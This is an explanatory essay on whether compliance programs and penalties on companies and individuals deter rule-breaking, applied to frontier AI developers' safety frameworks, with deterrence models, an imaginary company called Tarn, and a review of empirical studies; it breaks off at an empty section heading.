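# Do Compliance Programs and Individual Liability Deter Violations by Frontier AI Companies?

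## What is a compliance program, and what would a frontier AI violation be?

A compliance program is a company's system of rules, training, monitoring, reporting channels and discipline for preventing and detecting violations of law. Banks, drug makers, defense contractors and many other large companies have one. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have built something similar since 2023. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they test their models for severe risks and which safeguards they will apply. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish such a framework and comply with it.

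Lawyers and economists have argued for decades over whether internal compliance programs reduce wrongdoing or mainly protect the company once wrongdoing is discovered. They have argued for as long over whether punishing individuals deters violations, that is, prevents them through fear of the consequences, more than fining firms does. Most of the evidence on both questions comes from industries other than AI.

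### The seven elements

Modern compliance programs grew out of the 1970s and 1980s, when a number of defense firms defrauded the US government and contractors responded by agreeing to police themselves through internal policies. Soltes (2018), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corporate Compliance Programs*, notes that the arrangement suited both sides because the firms kept control of the process and regulators had fewer violations to look for.

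Congress worried that companies treated small fines as a cost of doing business. In 1984 it created the US Sentencing Commission to write sentencing policy for the federal courts. The idea of giving convicted companies credit for their compliance programs first came up a few years later, at the Commission's hearings on corporate sentencing (Grilli, Maass and Ray, *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, 2022). The resulting guidelines, which took effect on November 1, 1991, raise fines for culpable companies and lower them for companies that police themselves.

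To earn the credit, a company needs an "effective" program. The current text, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), sets seven minimum requirements:

1. **Standards and procedures** that can prevent and detect criminal conduct.
2. **Oversight.** The board understands and supervises the program, a senior executive carries overall responsibility, and whoever runs it from day to day has adequate resources and direct access to the board.
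3. **Screening.** The company makes reasonable efforts to keep people with a history of illegal conduct out of positions of authority.
4. **Training and communication**, for directors and executives as well as staff.
5. **Monitoring, auditing and reporting.** The company checks that people follow the program, evaluates it periodically, and gives employees a way to report suspected crimes without fear of retaliation.
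6. **Incentives and discipline**, including discipline for people who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a crime.
7. **Response.** After finding a crime, the company deals with it and changes the program to prevent a repeat.

Practitioners often regroup the list. *Reflections on the Impact of the "Seven Elements"*, an essay by a compliance officer in ACC Docket, a magazine for in-house lawyers, leaves out screening and counts monitoring and reporting separately. Under either version, a company can commit a crime and still qualify as having an effective program, because one failure does not by itself prove that the program is generally ineffective.

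The credit works through a points system. A judge starts from a base fine, which is the largest of a figure from a table (up to $150 million), the company's gain from the offense, and the loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The judge then multiplies the base fine by an amount that depends on the company's culpability score. Every company starts at five points. Involvement by senior people can add as many as five, an effective program takes off three, and prompt self-reporting with full cooperation and acceptance of responsibility takes off five. In an example Soltes takes from the legal scholar Frank Bowman, employees of a large firm cause a $10 million loss. The fine range is $20–40 million without an effective program and $4–8 million with one. Three points alone cannot produce a drop that large, so the two cases must also differ in self-reporting or in the part senior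 people played. In the most favorable cases, the reduction reaches 95%.

Of the 4,946 organizations that federal courts sentenced from fiscal year 1992 through 2021, Grilli and colleagues count only 11 that received the program credit. The guidelines have influenced companies mainly because other officials drew on them. In 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency adapted the criteria for a policy of waiving or reducing civil penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. In 1996 a Delaware court held in *Caremark* that directors have a duty to see that their company has adequate information and reporting systems. From 1999 the Department of Justice told prosecutors to weigh a company's program when deciding whether to charge it. One possible outcome is a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors suspend the charges while the company pays, reforms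 and avoids further violations. The Department's policy may partly explain why so few organizations received the credit, since companies with convincing programs can avoid being sentenced at all.

Companies responded to these incentives on a large scale. Chief compliance officer became a profession, and by 2015 Citigroup alone reported 26,000 compliance staff. This growth is not evidence that the programs worked. Witnesses told the Commission in 1990 that they believed the credit would deter crime, but companies had a strong financial reason to build programs whether or not it did.

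### What a safety framework contains

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is the most detailed comparison of AI companies' safety frameworks. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more later did the same. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. GovAI, a research institute for AI governance, gives the same total in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026).

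Most frameworks are chains of if-then commitments. The company describes a threat, such as a terrorist using a model to make a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold, the point at which the model would make that threat seriously worse. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training create a known threat. Staff then test the model. Careful testers first remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests and give it useful tools, since otherwise the result may understate what the model can do. If the model crosses the threshold, the company must secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft and limit what users can get from the model. If these safeguards are not ready, the company holds back the release or stops development.

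METR finds that all twelve frameworks include deployment safeguards and some form of accountability. Nine include capability thresholds, seven a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities, nine conditions for halting deployment and eight conditions for halting development. The documents have since become fuller, as legal deadlines neared. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an advocacy group's review of the leading companies, found that the updated versions still sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

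The table sets the seven elements beside their nearest counterparts in the frameworks as they stood in December 2025.

| Element in the sentencing guidelines | Nearest part of a safety framework |
|---|---|
| Standards and procedures | Capability thresholds and the safeguards that each one triggers |
| Oversight | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer; G42's Frontier AI Governance Board; quarterly reports to Magic's directors |
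| Screening | Absent from METR's nine common elements |
| Training and communication | NVIDIA's ongoing staff training; summaries of test results for staff at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Monitoring, auditing and reporting | Capability tests before and after release; internal audit at Microsoft; anonymous reports of noncompliance at Anthropic |
| Incentives and discipline | OpenAI's promise of "corrective action" where it substantiates a report |
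| Response | Incident plans; halting conditions; regular revision of the framework |

The match is looser than it appears in the table. Companies use conventional programs to monitor employees for crimes, but they use safety frameworks mainly to monitor models for dangerous abilities. The parts of the frameworks that govern people are shorter and vary a good deal. At Naver, the board or its risk committee makes the final decision on serious risks. At Cohere, the chief executive has delegated product release decisions to the chief scientist. Some companies are still adding to these parts. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the company's directors, the power to request external reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

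Another difference is that a frontier developer writes many of its own rules, whereas a bank's compliance program helps the bank obey rules that a legislature or regulator wrote. SB 53 requires the developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its rules.

### Three kinds of violation

"Violation" can therefore mean three different things at a frontier developer. An imaginary company, Tarn, can illustrate them.

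A company **breaches a direct duty** when it fails to do something a statute requires, whatever its own policies contain. SB 53, for example, requires a large developer to publish a transparency report no later than the release of a new frontier model. If Tarn releases its model in March and publishes the report in May, an outsider can establish the violation by comparing the two dates.

**Breach of a binding framework.** The company breaks a rule that it wrote and that a law requires it to follow. Tarn's published framework commits it to test whether the final version of each model can help with biological weapons. Under pressure from a rival's launch, the team tests an earlier version, trains the model for six more weeks and releases it without testing it again. Tarn has broken the law even though no statute mentions the test. Proving this kind of breach requires internal records and a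 precisely worded commitment. OpenAI's standard that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" a risk leaves far more room for argument than Tarn's promise to test the final version.

A company **breaches a voluntary promise** when it departs from a policy that no law makes binding. Suppose Tarn announces that outside experts will review every risk assessment, then skips a review to save money. Because the promise was not part of Tarn's legal framework, skipping the review does not violate the framework law. Tarn may still have violated other laws if the promise misled customers or investors.

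A company can have one safety framework that is legally binding and another that is voluntary. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 and, in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), described its older Responsible Scaling Policy as "our voluntary safety policy". Similarly, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its legal framework under the same law, while its older Preparedness Framework, according to OpenAI (2026), includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Whether it is illegal for one of these companies to break a safety commitment therefore depends partly on which document contains it.

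None of the three is the same as harm. Tarn could follow every rule and still release a model that helps someone carry out an attack. It could also break a rule by skipping a test on a model that turns out to be harmless.

### Who answers for a violation

Entity liability is the company's legal responsibility, and the company usually pays a fine or damages. Because a company can act only through people, US federal criminal law generally makes it vicariously liable, which means it is responsible for offenses its employees and other agents commit on its behalf. Individual liability is the legal responsibility of a person in the company, and the penalty can be a fine, a ban from the industry, loss of pay or prison. Federal prosecutors frequently charge a company and its people together. Employees don't always pay their own legal costs, damages or fines, because the company can cover them directly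 or through insurance, which is called indemnification.

Penalties are also either criminal or civil. In a US criminal case, the government must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and a convicted person may go to prison. Courts cannot imprison a convicted company, so they fine it, order it to compensate victims, or put it on probation for up to five years, sometimes on the condition that it build a compliance program. In a civil case, a regulator or private party usually has to show only that its claim is more likely true than not, and it can win money or a court order but not a prison sentence. The sentencing guidelines cover federal felonies and the most serious class of federal misdemeanor. They would not set the penalty for breaking a California AI statute, and in such a case the seven elements are only a standard for comparison.

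Cases against individuals often depend on what the person knew. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's definitions, a person "condoned" an offense if they knew of it and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or stop it. A person was "willfully ignorant" if they had information that would lead a reasonable person to investigate, and did not. If skipping Tarn's test were a crime, a safety lead who knew about it and let the launch proceed would have condoned it. An executive who saw that the test result was missing and did not ask why could be found willfully ignorant.

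These distinctions connect the two questions because the people who run a company can have different interests from the company itself. Suppose Tarn's head of product earns a bonus for launching before a rival, and the missing test would have taken three weeks. If a regulator fines Tarn two years later, the shareholders pay, while the head of product has already received the bonus and may have changed jobs. The prospect of that fine affects the launch decision only if someone inside Tarn creates a consequence for the person deciding, for example by blocking the launch or withholding the bonus. The compliance program is supposed to do this, but the people who run it also have careers to think about, and they may depend on the executives they are supposed to check for budget and promotion.

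The compliance officer writing in ACC Docket thinks programs fail because they may regulate lower-level employees but cannot stop the people in charge. The officer attributes this partly to most compliance officers being in middle management, where senior executives prefer to keep them. This is one practitioner's reading of three decades of scandals, not a measurement. Sentencing data weakly support it. Grilli and colleagues report that 58.3% of organizations sentenced under the fine guidelines received extra points because people with authority took part in the offense or tolerated it. But 70.4% of sentenced organizations had fewer than 50 employees, and in a firm that small the owner may well be the offender, so we can infer little from the 58.3% figure about a developer with thousands of staff.

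Under the guidelines, a company generally loses the credit for its compliance program if a senior executive took part in the offense, condoned it or was willfully ignorant of it. Even with good training and a well-run hotline, the company can then keep the credit only if it meets all four of these conditions: the head of compliance reports directly to the board, the program caught the offense before outsiders did or were likely to, the company promptly told the authorities, and nobody running the program was involved.

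## How are penalties on firms and on people supposed to work?

Most theories of corporate punishment start from a rule that the economist Gary Becker set out in 1968. Someone considering a violation compares the gain with the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. The penalty deters the violation only if:

probability × penalty > gain

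Suppose Tarn, the imaginary developer, can launch before a rival and earn an extra $300 million by skipping a safety test, and regulators have a 10% chance of finding out. A $300 million fine would have an expected cost of only $30 million. The fine would have to exceed $3 billion to make obeying the rule more profitable on average.

Economists often base the penalty on the harm instead of the gain. The fine then equals the harm to others divided by the probability of detection, a rule that *Corporate Crime and Deterrence* (Hamdani and Klement, 2008) also traces to Becker. Under this rule, a company commits a violation only if its gain exceeds the harm to others. The rule is harder to apply to a skipped safety test, because nobody knows how to price a small chance of a catastrophe.

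### When the company cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full penalty. If courts can reach only $1 billion of Tarn's assets, a $3 billion fine deters it no more than a $1 billion fine does. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty cannot exceed $100 million, a third of the gain, however large a fine the legislature allows.

Coffee (1981) called this the "deterrence trap" in *No Soul to Damn*. In his example, a firm worth $10 million can gain $1 million from a crime with an 8% chance of detection. Deterring the crime would take a fine of $12.5 million, which the firm does not have and probably could not borrow, since lenders would be wary of a newly convicted company. A legal cap on fines can create the same problem for a rich company, and the caps in the new US state AI laws are a tiny fraction of $3 billion.

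The trap matters most where violations are easy to hide. Coffee thought economists had focused too much on price-fixing, which involves many firms and employees, any of whom may expose it. A violation inside one company is easier to conceal, and people who commit safety violations can often tell themselves they made a judgment call. Both points apply to Tarn's missing test. Better detection would help where a bigger fine cannot, because if the probability of detection were above 30%, Tarn's $1 billion would be enough to deter the violation.

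Very large penalties also hurt bystanders. After a court convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying documents about its client Enron, the firm went out of business and 28,000 US employees lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

Hamdani and Klement argue that the threat of ruin can make large, decentralized firms less careful, contrary to what defenders of such penalties claim, because these firms cannot realistically eliminate all misconduct. For example, a firm worth $1 billion that any conviction would destroy has a 99.8% chance of ruin if its staff commit 60 offenses, each with a 10% chance of detection. A program that halves the offenses lowers that chance only to 95.8%, which is worth about $40 million to the firm. If the penalty were instead a fine of $30 million per detected offense, the same program would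 save $90 million. If the program cost $60 million, it would be worthwhile for a firm facing fines but not for one facing ruin.

### The person who decides

Tarn's head of product decides when to launch, but a fine on the company affects that person only indirectly. Suppose an early launch is worth $5 million to them in bonus and stock. If the chance of detection is 10%, a personal sanction would have to exceed $50 million to deter them, and few people have that much. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, give this lack of personal wealth as a principal reason for holding companies liable at all.

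There is a good case for punishing only the company and leaving it to discipline its staff. If Tarn had to pay for all the harm its employees caused, it would have a reason to prevent that harm. A company often knows better than a prosecutor who did what, and can act more cheaply. It can withhold bonuses, tie pay to long-run profits so that later fines reduce it, or pay above the market rate so that employees lose more if they are dismissed. Polinsky and Shavell (1993) show mathematically in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* that if employees have enough to lose, liability on the firm alone leads them to take the right amount of care.

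The amount an employee must stand to lose can be large, however. In one of Polinsky and Shavell's illustrations, an employee who must be paid at least $50,000 for their work could cause a $1 million accident. To make the employee careful enough, the employer must be able to seize $939,000 of their assets. In practice, a dismissed employee can get another job, and a company that sues can collect only the assets it can find.

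In their main example, an employee can take care at a personal cost of $2,000, which reduces the chance of an accident causing $500,000 of harm from 4% to 1%. Care is worthwhile because it prevents $15,000 of expected harm. But after an accident, the employer can at most withhold a wage of about $32,000. Reducing the risk of that loss by three percentage points is worth less than $1,000 to the employee, who therefore does not take care. If the state can also fine the employee $100,000, taking care becomes worth about $4,000 to the employee, who then does so.

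The employer benefits too. It pays slightly higher wages to people who risk being fined, but its cost per unit of output falls from $50,000 to $38,000 because it pays for fewer accidents. Polinsky and Shavell would also subtract the employee's fine from the employer's liability, since the employer already pays for it through wages, which would lower the cost to $37,000. Arlen and Kraakman accept the subtraction for accidents but not for deliberate wrongs, because a company has no reason to compensate employees for the risk of being punished for crimes it does not want them to commit.

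Even the state cannot collect a fine larger than a person's assets. Where that limit makes fines too small to deter violations, Polinsky and Shavell argue for prison, provided its cost to society is low enough. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) similarly treat prison as a second-best option for environmental harm when a person's assets limit how well fines deter. For Tarn's head of product, the prospect of prison would have to be as bad as losing $50 million. Polinsky and Shavell would punish only employees who fell below a set standard of care, so that the threat of prison could deter violations without many people being imprisoned. They concede that mistakes by courts weaken the argument. A manager who fears a wrongful conviction may take excessive precautions or avoid useful work.

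Company discipline can also fail for reasons unrelated to wealth. The company may not be able to tell who was responsible, or the manager may already have left. Dismissal is also no threat to a manager who expected to be fired even without the violation. Arlen and Kraakman cite early empirical work to suggest that such conflicts between managers and owners may explain most wrongdoing at publicly held firms.

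The argument for punishing both the company and the person rests largely on detection. Suppose Tarn holds $15 million of the head of product's unvested stock and will cancel it if the skipped test comes to light. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected loss is $1.5 million, far below the $5 million gain. If Tarn's own monitoring raised the chance to 40%, the expected loss would be $6 million, enough to outweigh the gain. Governments acting alone rarely detect enough corporate crime to deter individuals, so in theory, holding the company liable gives it a reason to watch its staff and hand over evidence. Coffee adds that prosecuting both is efficient, because the same evidence serves both cases and each defendant has a reason to testify against the others.

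### Why a company might choose not to look

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, identified a flaw in this plan. Monitoring staff lowers a company's fines by deterring some offenses, but raises them by uncovering others that would have stayed hidden.

Suppose Tarn's staff commit 10 offenses a year, regulators detect 10% of them, and Tarn pays $100 million for each one detected. Its expected fines are $100 million a year. A $5 million monitoring program would cut the offenses to 6 but raise the detection rate to 40%, so expected fines would rise to $240 million. The program would prevent four offenses but leave Tarn $145 million worse off, including the program's cost.

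The program loses Tarn money however high the fine is. If the fine is F, Tarn expects to pay F without the program and 2.4F plus $5 million with it. With detection at 40%, the program would have to cut the offenses from 10 to 2 to pay for itself. If the offenses are profitable, Tarn also loses the profit on those the program prevents.

The problem arises because what a company discovers often reaches the authorities. Prosecutors can subpoena its records, and a company cannot invoke the constitutional right against self-incrimination to withhold them. Employees may also report what they know, sometimes for a reward. Arlen and Kraakman cite the case against the trading firm Princeton Newport, which the government built on the firm's trading records and recordings of its traders' phone calls. A frontier developer produces similar evidence when it logs every safety test and every decision to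 override one.

Measures that make an offense harder to commit without making it easier to detect do not have this drawback. Tarn could install a software lock that blocks a release until someone enters a test result, or stop paying bonuses for meeting launch dates. Arlen and Kraakman think ordinary liability is usually enough to encourage such steps, because the company keeps the full saving in fines. Companies need a further incentive to monitor, investigate and report their own offenses.

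### The case for mitigation credit

One solution is mitigation credit, a lower fine for companies that monitor and report. Tarn's program saves money only if 2.4 times the reduced fine, plus the $5 million cost, is less than $100 million. The reduced fine must therefore be below about $39.6 million, a discount of just over 60%.

| Tarn's situation | Offenses | Detection rate | Fine per detected offense | Expected fines plus program cost |
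|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 10 | 10% | $100 million | $100 million |
| Monitoring, no credit | 6 | 40% | $100 million | $245 million |
| Monitoring, break-even credit | 6 | 40% | $39.6 million | $100 million |
| Monitoring, fine matched to harm | 6 | 40% | $25 million | $65 million |

The last row follows a rule that Arlen and Kraakman propose. A company that monitors properly should still pay the harm divided by the probability of detection, but the calculation should use the higher probability that its monitoring creates. If each offense does $10 million of harm, the fine is $100 million at 10% detection and $25 million at 40%. Either way, each offense costs Tarn $10 million in expectation. Monitoring now saves Tarn $35 million, which equals society's gain from $40 million less harm minus the $5 million cost of the program.

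Arlen and Kraakman would not reduce the fine to zero. A company that escaped all liability by running a good compliance program would have little reason to fix a bonus scheme that encourages violations, or to limit activities that remain dangerous despite the program. They also acknowledge that courts may misjudge how much monitoring is enough. If the standard is too low, companies will monitor too little and still get the reduced fine.

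The credit also has to make self-reporting worthwhile. If Tarn reports an offense it has found, it pays $25 million for certain, while staying silent risks a $100 million fine. Tarn will report only if it thinks the authorities have more than a 25% chance of finding the offense anyway. If it thinks the chance is lower, the gap between the two fines must be wider to make it report.

A compliance program deters employees only if they believe the company is really watching. Suppose Tarn announces the program and its staff believe it, so they commit only 6 offenses. Running the program costs Tarn $65 million in all. If Tarn secretly doesn't run it, Tarn pays the full fine on each detected offense, but regulators still detect only 10% of offenses, so the total is $60 million. Tarn is slightly better off pretending, and employees who work this out will stop being deterred. Here, the full fine must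 be above about $108 million to make the real program cheaper than the fake one. Even a fine that high works only if a court can later tell a real program from a fake one.

Arlen and Kraakman concluded that the federal sentencing guidelines, which follow the same general pattern, did not give companies enough incentive to monitor, investigate and report.

### Guilt, shame and the workplace

In all of these models, the decision-maker calculates costs and benefits. Arlen and Kornhauser, in *Battle for our Souls*, argue that psychological research does not support this assumption. People want to see themselves as decent and to have others see them that way, so a law can also deter by expressing society's condemnation of an act. But people make most ethical decisions quickly and by intuition, and they usually follow self-interest unless the wrongness of the act is hard to ignore at that moment.

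Employers control much of what people notice at that moment. In Arlen and Kornhauser's account, a company can weaken guilt and shame by encouraging loyalty to the team, keeping people under constant time pressure, or spreading a decision across a group so that nobody feels responsible. It can also excuse high performers who break the law, which teaches everyone else that the law does not matter there. If eight people at Tarn had until Friday to approve a launch, and all of them believed the world was safer if Tarn stayed ahead of its rivals, they could skip the test without any of them feeling they had done wrong.

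Arlen and Kornhauser argue that condemnation deters only if companies are liable for all their employees' misconduct, penalties are large enough to remove the profit, and individual wrongdoers face a substantial risk of conviction. Some other scholars have concluded nearly the opposite, that the power of social norms could let governments rely less on punishment. Arlen and Kornhauser would not let a company escape liability because it has a compliance program, since line managers can push staff toward misconduct even when the program is good. They favor large rewards for self-reporting and full cooperation, because the authorities rarely detect misconduct by themselves. Their proposal is still a theory that infers the effects of liability rules from research on how people make decisions.

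### When breaking the rule is profitable

The case for mitigation credit assumes that the full fine is high enough for the company to want fewer violations. That assumption fails for Tarn's skipped test. Skipping the test is worth $300 million to Tarn, and with $1 billion in reachable assets and a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty cannot exceed $100 million. Tarn's expected gain is therefore at least $200 million, and its owners have more reason to reward the head of product than to discipline them.

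*Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) models companies in this position. A manager divides effort between a useful activity and a harmful one, and the shareholders choose what share of profits to pay the manager. In the paper's numerical example, a fine equal to about 13% of the profits from misconduct cuts the harm from 9.0 units to 7.65 if the manager's contract stays the same. But the fine also weakens the manager's incentive to work, so the shareholders raise the profit share from 0.40% to 0.42%. Harm then rises to 8.17, which undoes nearly two-fifths of the improvement.

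Shareholders can offset fines on the manager in the same way, but giving up a larger share of profits can be expensive, and indemnifying the manager is usually cheaper. An indemnified manager behaves as if there were no fine, and the company bears what is often a small penalty. A $50 million personal fine would not deter Tarn's head of product if Tarn paid it.

Admati and colleagues also find that mitigation credit can increase the harm from misconduct. In one version of their model, the fine takes two-thirds of the profits from misconduct, and a company can earn a 40% discount by adopting a program that raises the chance of detection in each period from 40% to 60%. The program shortens the expected duration of the misconduct by a third. But because the discount makes misconduct more profitable, the company does much more of it while it lasts, and expected harm rises from 7.1 units to 8.7.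 If the law required the program without offering a discount, expected harm would fall to 5.1. Discounts for self-reporting can also increase harm. At the same level of fine, a 50% discount raises expected harm from 7.9 to 9.2, and a 90% discount raises it to 11.6.

The results depend on the size of the fine. When the fine takes only a third of the profits, the discount for having a program reduces harm from 13.1 units to 10.9. When it takes a sixth, the company ignores the offer. The mandatory program does better than the voluntary one at all three levels of fine.

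The two models differ on discounts because they rest on different assumptions about who wants the violation and what the discount does. In Arlen and Kraakman's model, monitoring deters employees, and the discount only offsets the company's higher risk of detection: a 40% chance of a $25 million fine has the same expected cost as a 10% chance of a $100 million fine. In Admati and colleagues' model, the manager is doing what the shareholders want. The authorities eventually catch and fine any company that continues its misconduct, so a discount only makes the misconduct cheaper. If the opportunity for misconduct arises only once, the company will adopt a voluntary program only if the discount lowers its expected fine, so the offer either changes nothing or increases the harm.

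A frontier developer could face both situations. If a researcher at Tarn falsifies a test result to meet a personal target, in a way that would hurt the company, mitigation credit gives Tarn a reason to detect it. If the chief executive skips the test because the launch is worth more than any likely fine, the credit may only reduce the fine for doing so.

Admati and colleagues think criminal liability for leaders may be the most powerful deterrent to profitable misconduct, because a company cannot serve an executive's prison sentence. They would extend this liability to leaders who benefit from violations and avoid learning about them. But they note that companies can still pay for an expensive legal defense, that the standard for conviction is high, and that prosecutors have often been reluctant to charge executives or have failed to convict them.

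## Do firms with compliance programs break fewer rules?

In theory, a compliance program can reduce violations, or it can reduce only the fine. Studies comparing companies with stronger and weaker programs conflict on which is more common. Some find fewer lawsuits and fines at companies whose staff use the program heavily, while others find that companies with fuller programs break just as many rules. Where studies find a benefit, it is usually modest. Most of the studies also rely on recorded violations, which are a poor guide to actual ones, and compare companies that decided for themselves whether to build a program.

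### Why a good program can make the record worse

*Ethical Compliance Programs and Corporate Illegality* (McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers, 2002) tested the assumption behind the US sentencing guidelines that companies with ethics programs commit fewer offenses. It compared companies' ethics programs with their records of breaking federal workplace-safety rules. Companies with more developed programs did not have fewer violations. Financial performance was the only background factor that made a clear difference, with more violations at companies whose profits were declining.

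This finding is weaker evidence against compliance programs than it seems. A code of ethics and a course on conflicts of interest do little to keep safety guards on machines, so a general ethics program could reduce bribery without improving safety. The study also counts the violations that inspectors recorded, which depend on where inspectors go and what they can find there.

The monitoring that can raise a company's fines also adds to its recorded violations. Suppose staff at Tarn break safety rules 100 times a year, and 10% of these breaches are discovered. A good program cuts the breaches to 60, but its audits and hotline raise the share discovered to 40%, so recorded violations rise from 10 to 24. A bad program doesn't change conduct but teaches staff to keep problems out of writing, which can lower the number recorded.

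| Tarn's program | Actual breaches | Share that comes to light | Recorded breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Good program | 60 | 40% | 24 |
| Program that teaches concealment | 100 | 5% | 5 |

A researcher who sees only the last column would rank the concealment program best and the good program worst.

Sometimes only a tiny share of violations reaches an official record. In the 2003–04 financial year, Australia's competition and consumer regulator received 48,724 complaints and inquiries, investigated 634 and took 20 to court. Many of the others were probably groundless or just questions, but a study that relied on court cases would still miss nearly all violations. *Building Better Compliance*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, points out that a year without enforcement actions is equally consistent with full compliance and rampant violation.

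Companies' own data have similar gaps. Benjamin van Rooij and Melissa Rorie, who study corporate compliance, note in *How Can We Tell Whether Compliance Programs Work?*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that companies are better at tracking training sessions and spending on safety equipment, which measure effort, than at counting violations. Companies report some violations to regulators, but they are unlikely to report the most serious ones because they fear liability. Inspectors may also see a workplace in unusually good condition because managers tidied it up for the visit.

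Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring violations with a method that the program cannot affect. Suppose inspectors arrived unannounced at randomly chosen companies and caught 20% of the breaches at each one. At Tarn, they would record 20 breaches with no program, 12 with the good program and 20 with the program that teaches concealment. These counts would rank the programs correctly, as long as the concealment did not also fool the inspectors.

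Researchers can also study outcomes that are hard to hide, such as deaths at work, or combine several imperfect sources. *Building Better Compliance* praises the legal scholars Dorothy Lund and Natasha Sarin for combining three in *Corporate Crime and Punishment*: reports of suspicious financial activity, consumer complaints to a federal agency, and whistleblower reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Each source has its own bias. For example, a publicity campaign could increase consumer complaints without any change in conduct, but it would be unlikely to affect all three sources.

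Van Rooij and Rorie recommend that researchers watch people work inside companies, interview them at length, and combine what they learn with quantitative data. Few academics get this access because companies worry about confidentiality and about liability for what researchers might find.

### Nearly every large company has some kind of program

Researchers comparing companies with and without programs must also decide what counts as a program. In *Do Businesses Take Compliance Systems Seriously?*, Parker and Nielsen (2006) surveyed 999 of the 2,500 largest businesses in Australia. They asked each business 21 yes-or-no questions about what it had done to comply with competition and consumer law, such as whether managers had to report regularly on compliance.

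Only 3.4% of the businesses had none of the 21 elements, but 46.2% had a quarter or fewer, and 6.3% had more than three-quarters. The common elements were ones a business might want anyway for commercial reasons, such as a clear system for handling customer complaints (91%) and records of complaints (87%). Fewer than half had a written policy on complying with this area of law, and 17% had outside professionals systematically audit them for breaches. In the previous five years, 12% had disciplined someone for breaching the policy.

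Staffing was also thin. About 14% of the businesses that answered had no staff time dedicated to this area of law, and another 45% had less than one full-time position. Some of these businesses may have had general compliance departments that the question missed. Parker and Nielsen conclude that implementation was overall "partial, symbolic and half-hearted."

Weaver, Treviño and Cochran found a similar pattern among the largest US companies in *Corporate Ethics Practices in the Mid-1990's* (1999). Most had adopted ethics policies, but some did much more than others to put them into practice.

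A study that records only whether a company has a program puts a written policy in the same category as a staffed department with audits and discipline. If only the second kind works, the average effect across both will be small. This could explain some of the null results, but it could also be used to explain away any null result, so researchers need to define what counts as a serious program before they look at the violations.

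In the 2006 article, Parker and Nielsen compared the formal elements with compliance management in practice, a score based on how far each business agreed with 14 statements about what its managers did. Businesses with more formal elements scored higher, but the article did not count violations. In a 2009 article based on the same survey, *Corporate Compliance Systems: Could They Make Any Difference?*, they concluded that formal systems can help but that managers' commitment matters too. The scores are the businesses' own ratings, and the survey covers a single point in time. Managers who already took the law seriously may have built the systems, in which case the systems would not have caused the better management.

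### Companies in trouble adopt programs

Many companies build or upgrade a program because a regulator has caught them. Before the survey, Parker and a research team interviewed 100 regulators, lawyers, compliance advisers and business people in Australia. Several lawyers said their clients improved their programs after trouble with the regulator, often in the hope of a smaller penalty. The survey results fit this account, since businesses that the regulator had investigated in the previous six years had more program elements in three of the four groups that Parker and Nielsen measured: training, management accountability, and performance measurement and discipline. The exception was complaints handling, which most businesses had anyway.

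This pattern can make a working program look harmful. In an industry of 100 companies, for example, 20 might commit 50 violations a year each and the other 80 might commit 10 each. If the regulator investigates the worst 20 and they all adopt programs that cut their violations to 30 each, the programs prevent 400 violations a year. But a researcher who then compares the two groups, even with perfect data on violations, will find that the average company with a program commits three times as many violations as the average company without one.

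Selection can also work in the opposite direction. Careful managers may both build programs and obey the law, and profitable companies can afford compliance staff while feeling less pressure to break rules. Programs at these companies would look effective even if they did nothing. Researchers usually cannot tell from a one-time survey which kind of selection is stronger.

Following the same companies over time helps. In the example, the researcher would see violations at the 20 companies fall from 50 to 30. But a company in trouble often improves for reasons other than a compliance program. It may have had an unusually bad year, replaced its executives, or become more careful because the regulator was watching. Conditions across an industry can also change. *Building Better Compliance* cites US air pollution, which has fallen markedly over fifty years. Regulators have long claimed credit,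 but some of the improvement came from polluting industries moving abroad.

A stronger design would compare companies that adopt programs with similar companies that adopt them later. Even better, a large company could introduce a program at randomly chosen branches and compare them with the rest. If a law requires programs only at companies above a certain size, researchers can compare companies just above and just below the threshold, which should otherwise be similar. These designs still leave the measurement problem. Even in a perfectly randomized trial, if only recorded breaches were counted, the good program at Tarn would appear to have raised violations from 10 to 24. A convincing study therefore needs an independent measure of conduct as well as a fair comparison.

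National trends are even less informative. Stucke, a law professor, writes in *In Search of Effective Ethics & Compliance Programs* (2014) that illegal and unethical corporate conduct remained pervasive more than two decades after the sentencing guidelines gave companies a reason to build compliance programs. This is evidence against the claim that the guidelines solved the problem, but it doesn't show whether the programs reduced violations, because nobody knows how many would have occurred without the programs.

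### Companies that receive more internal reports

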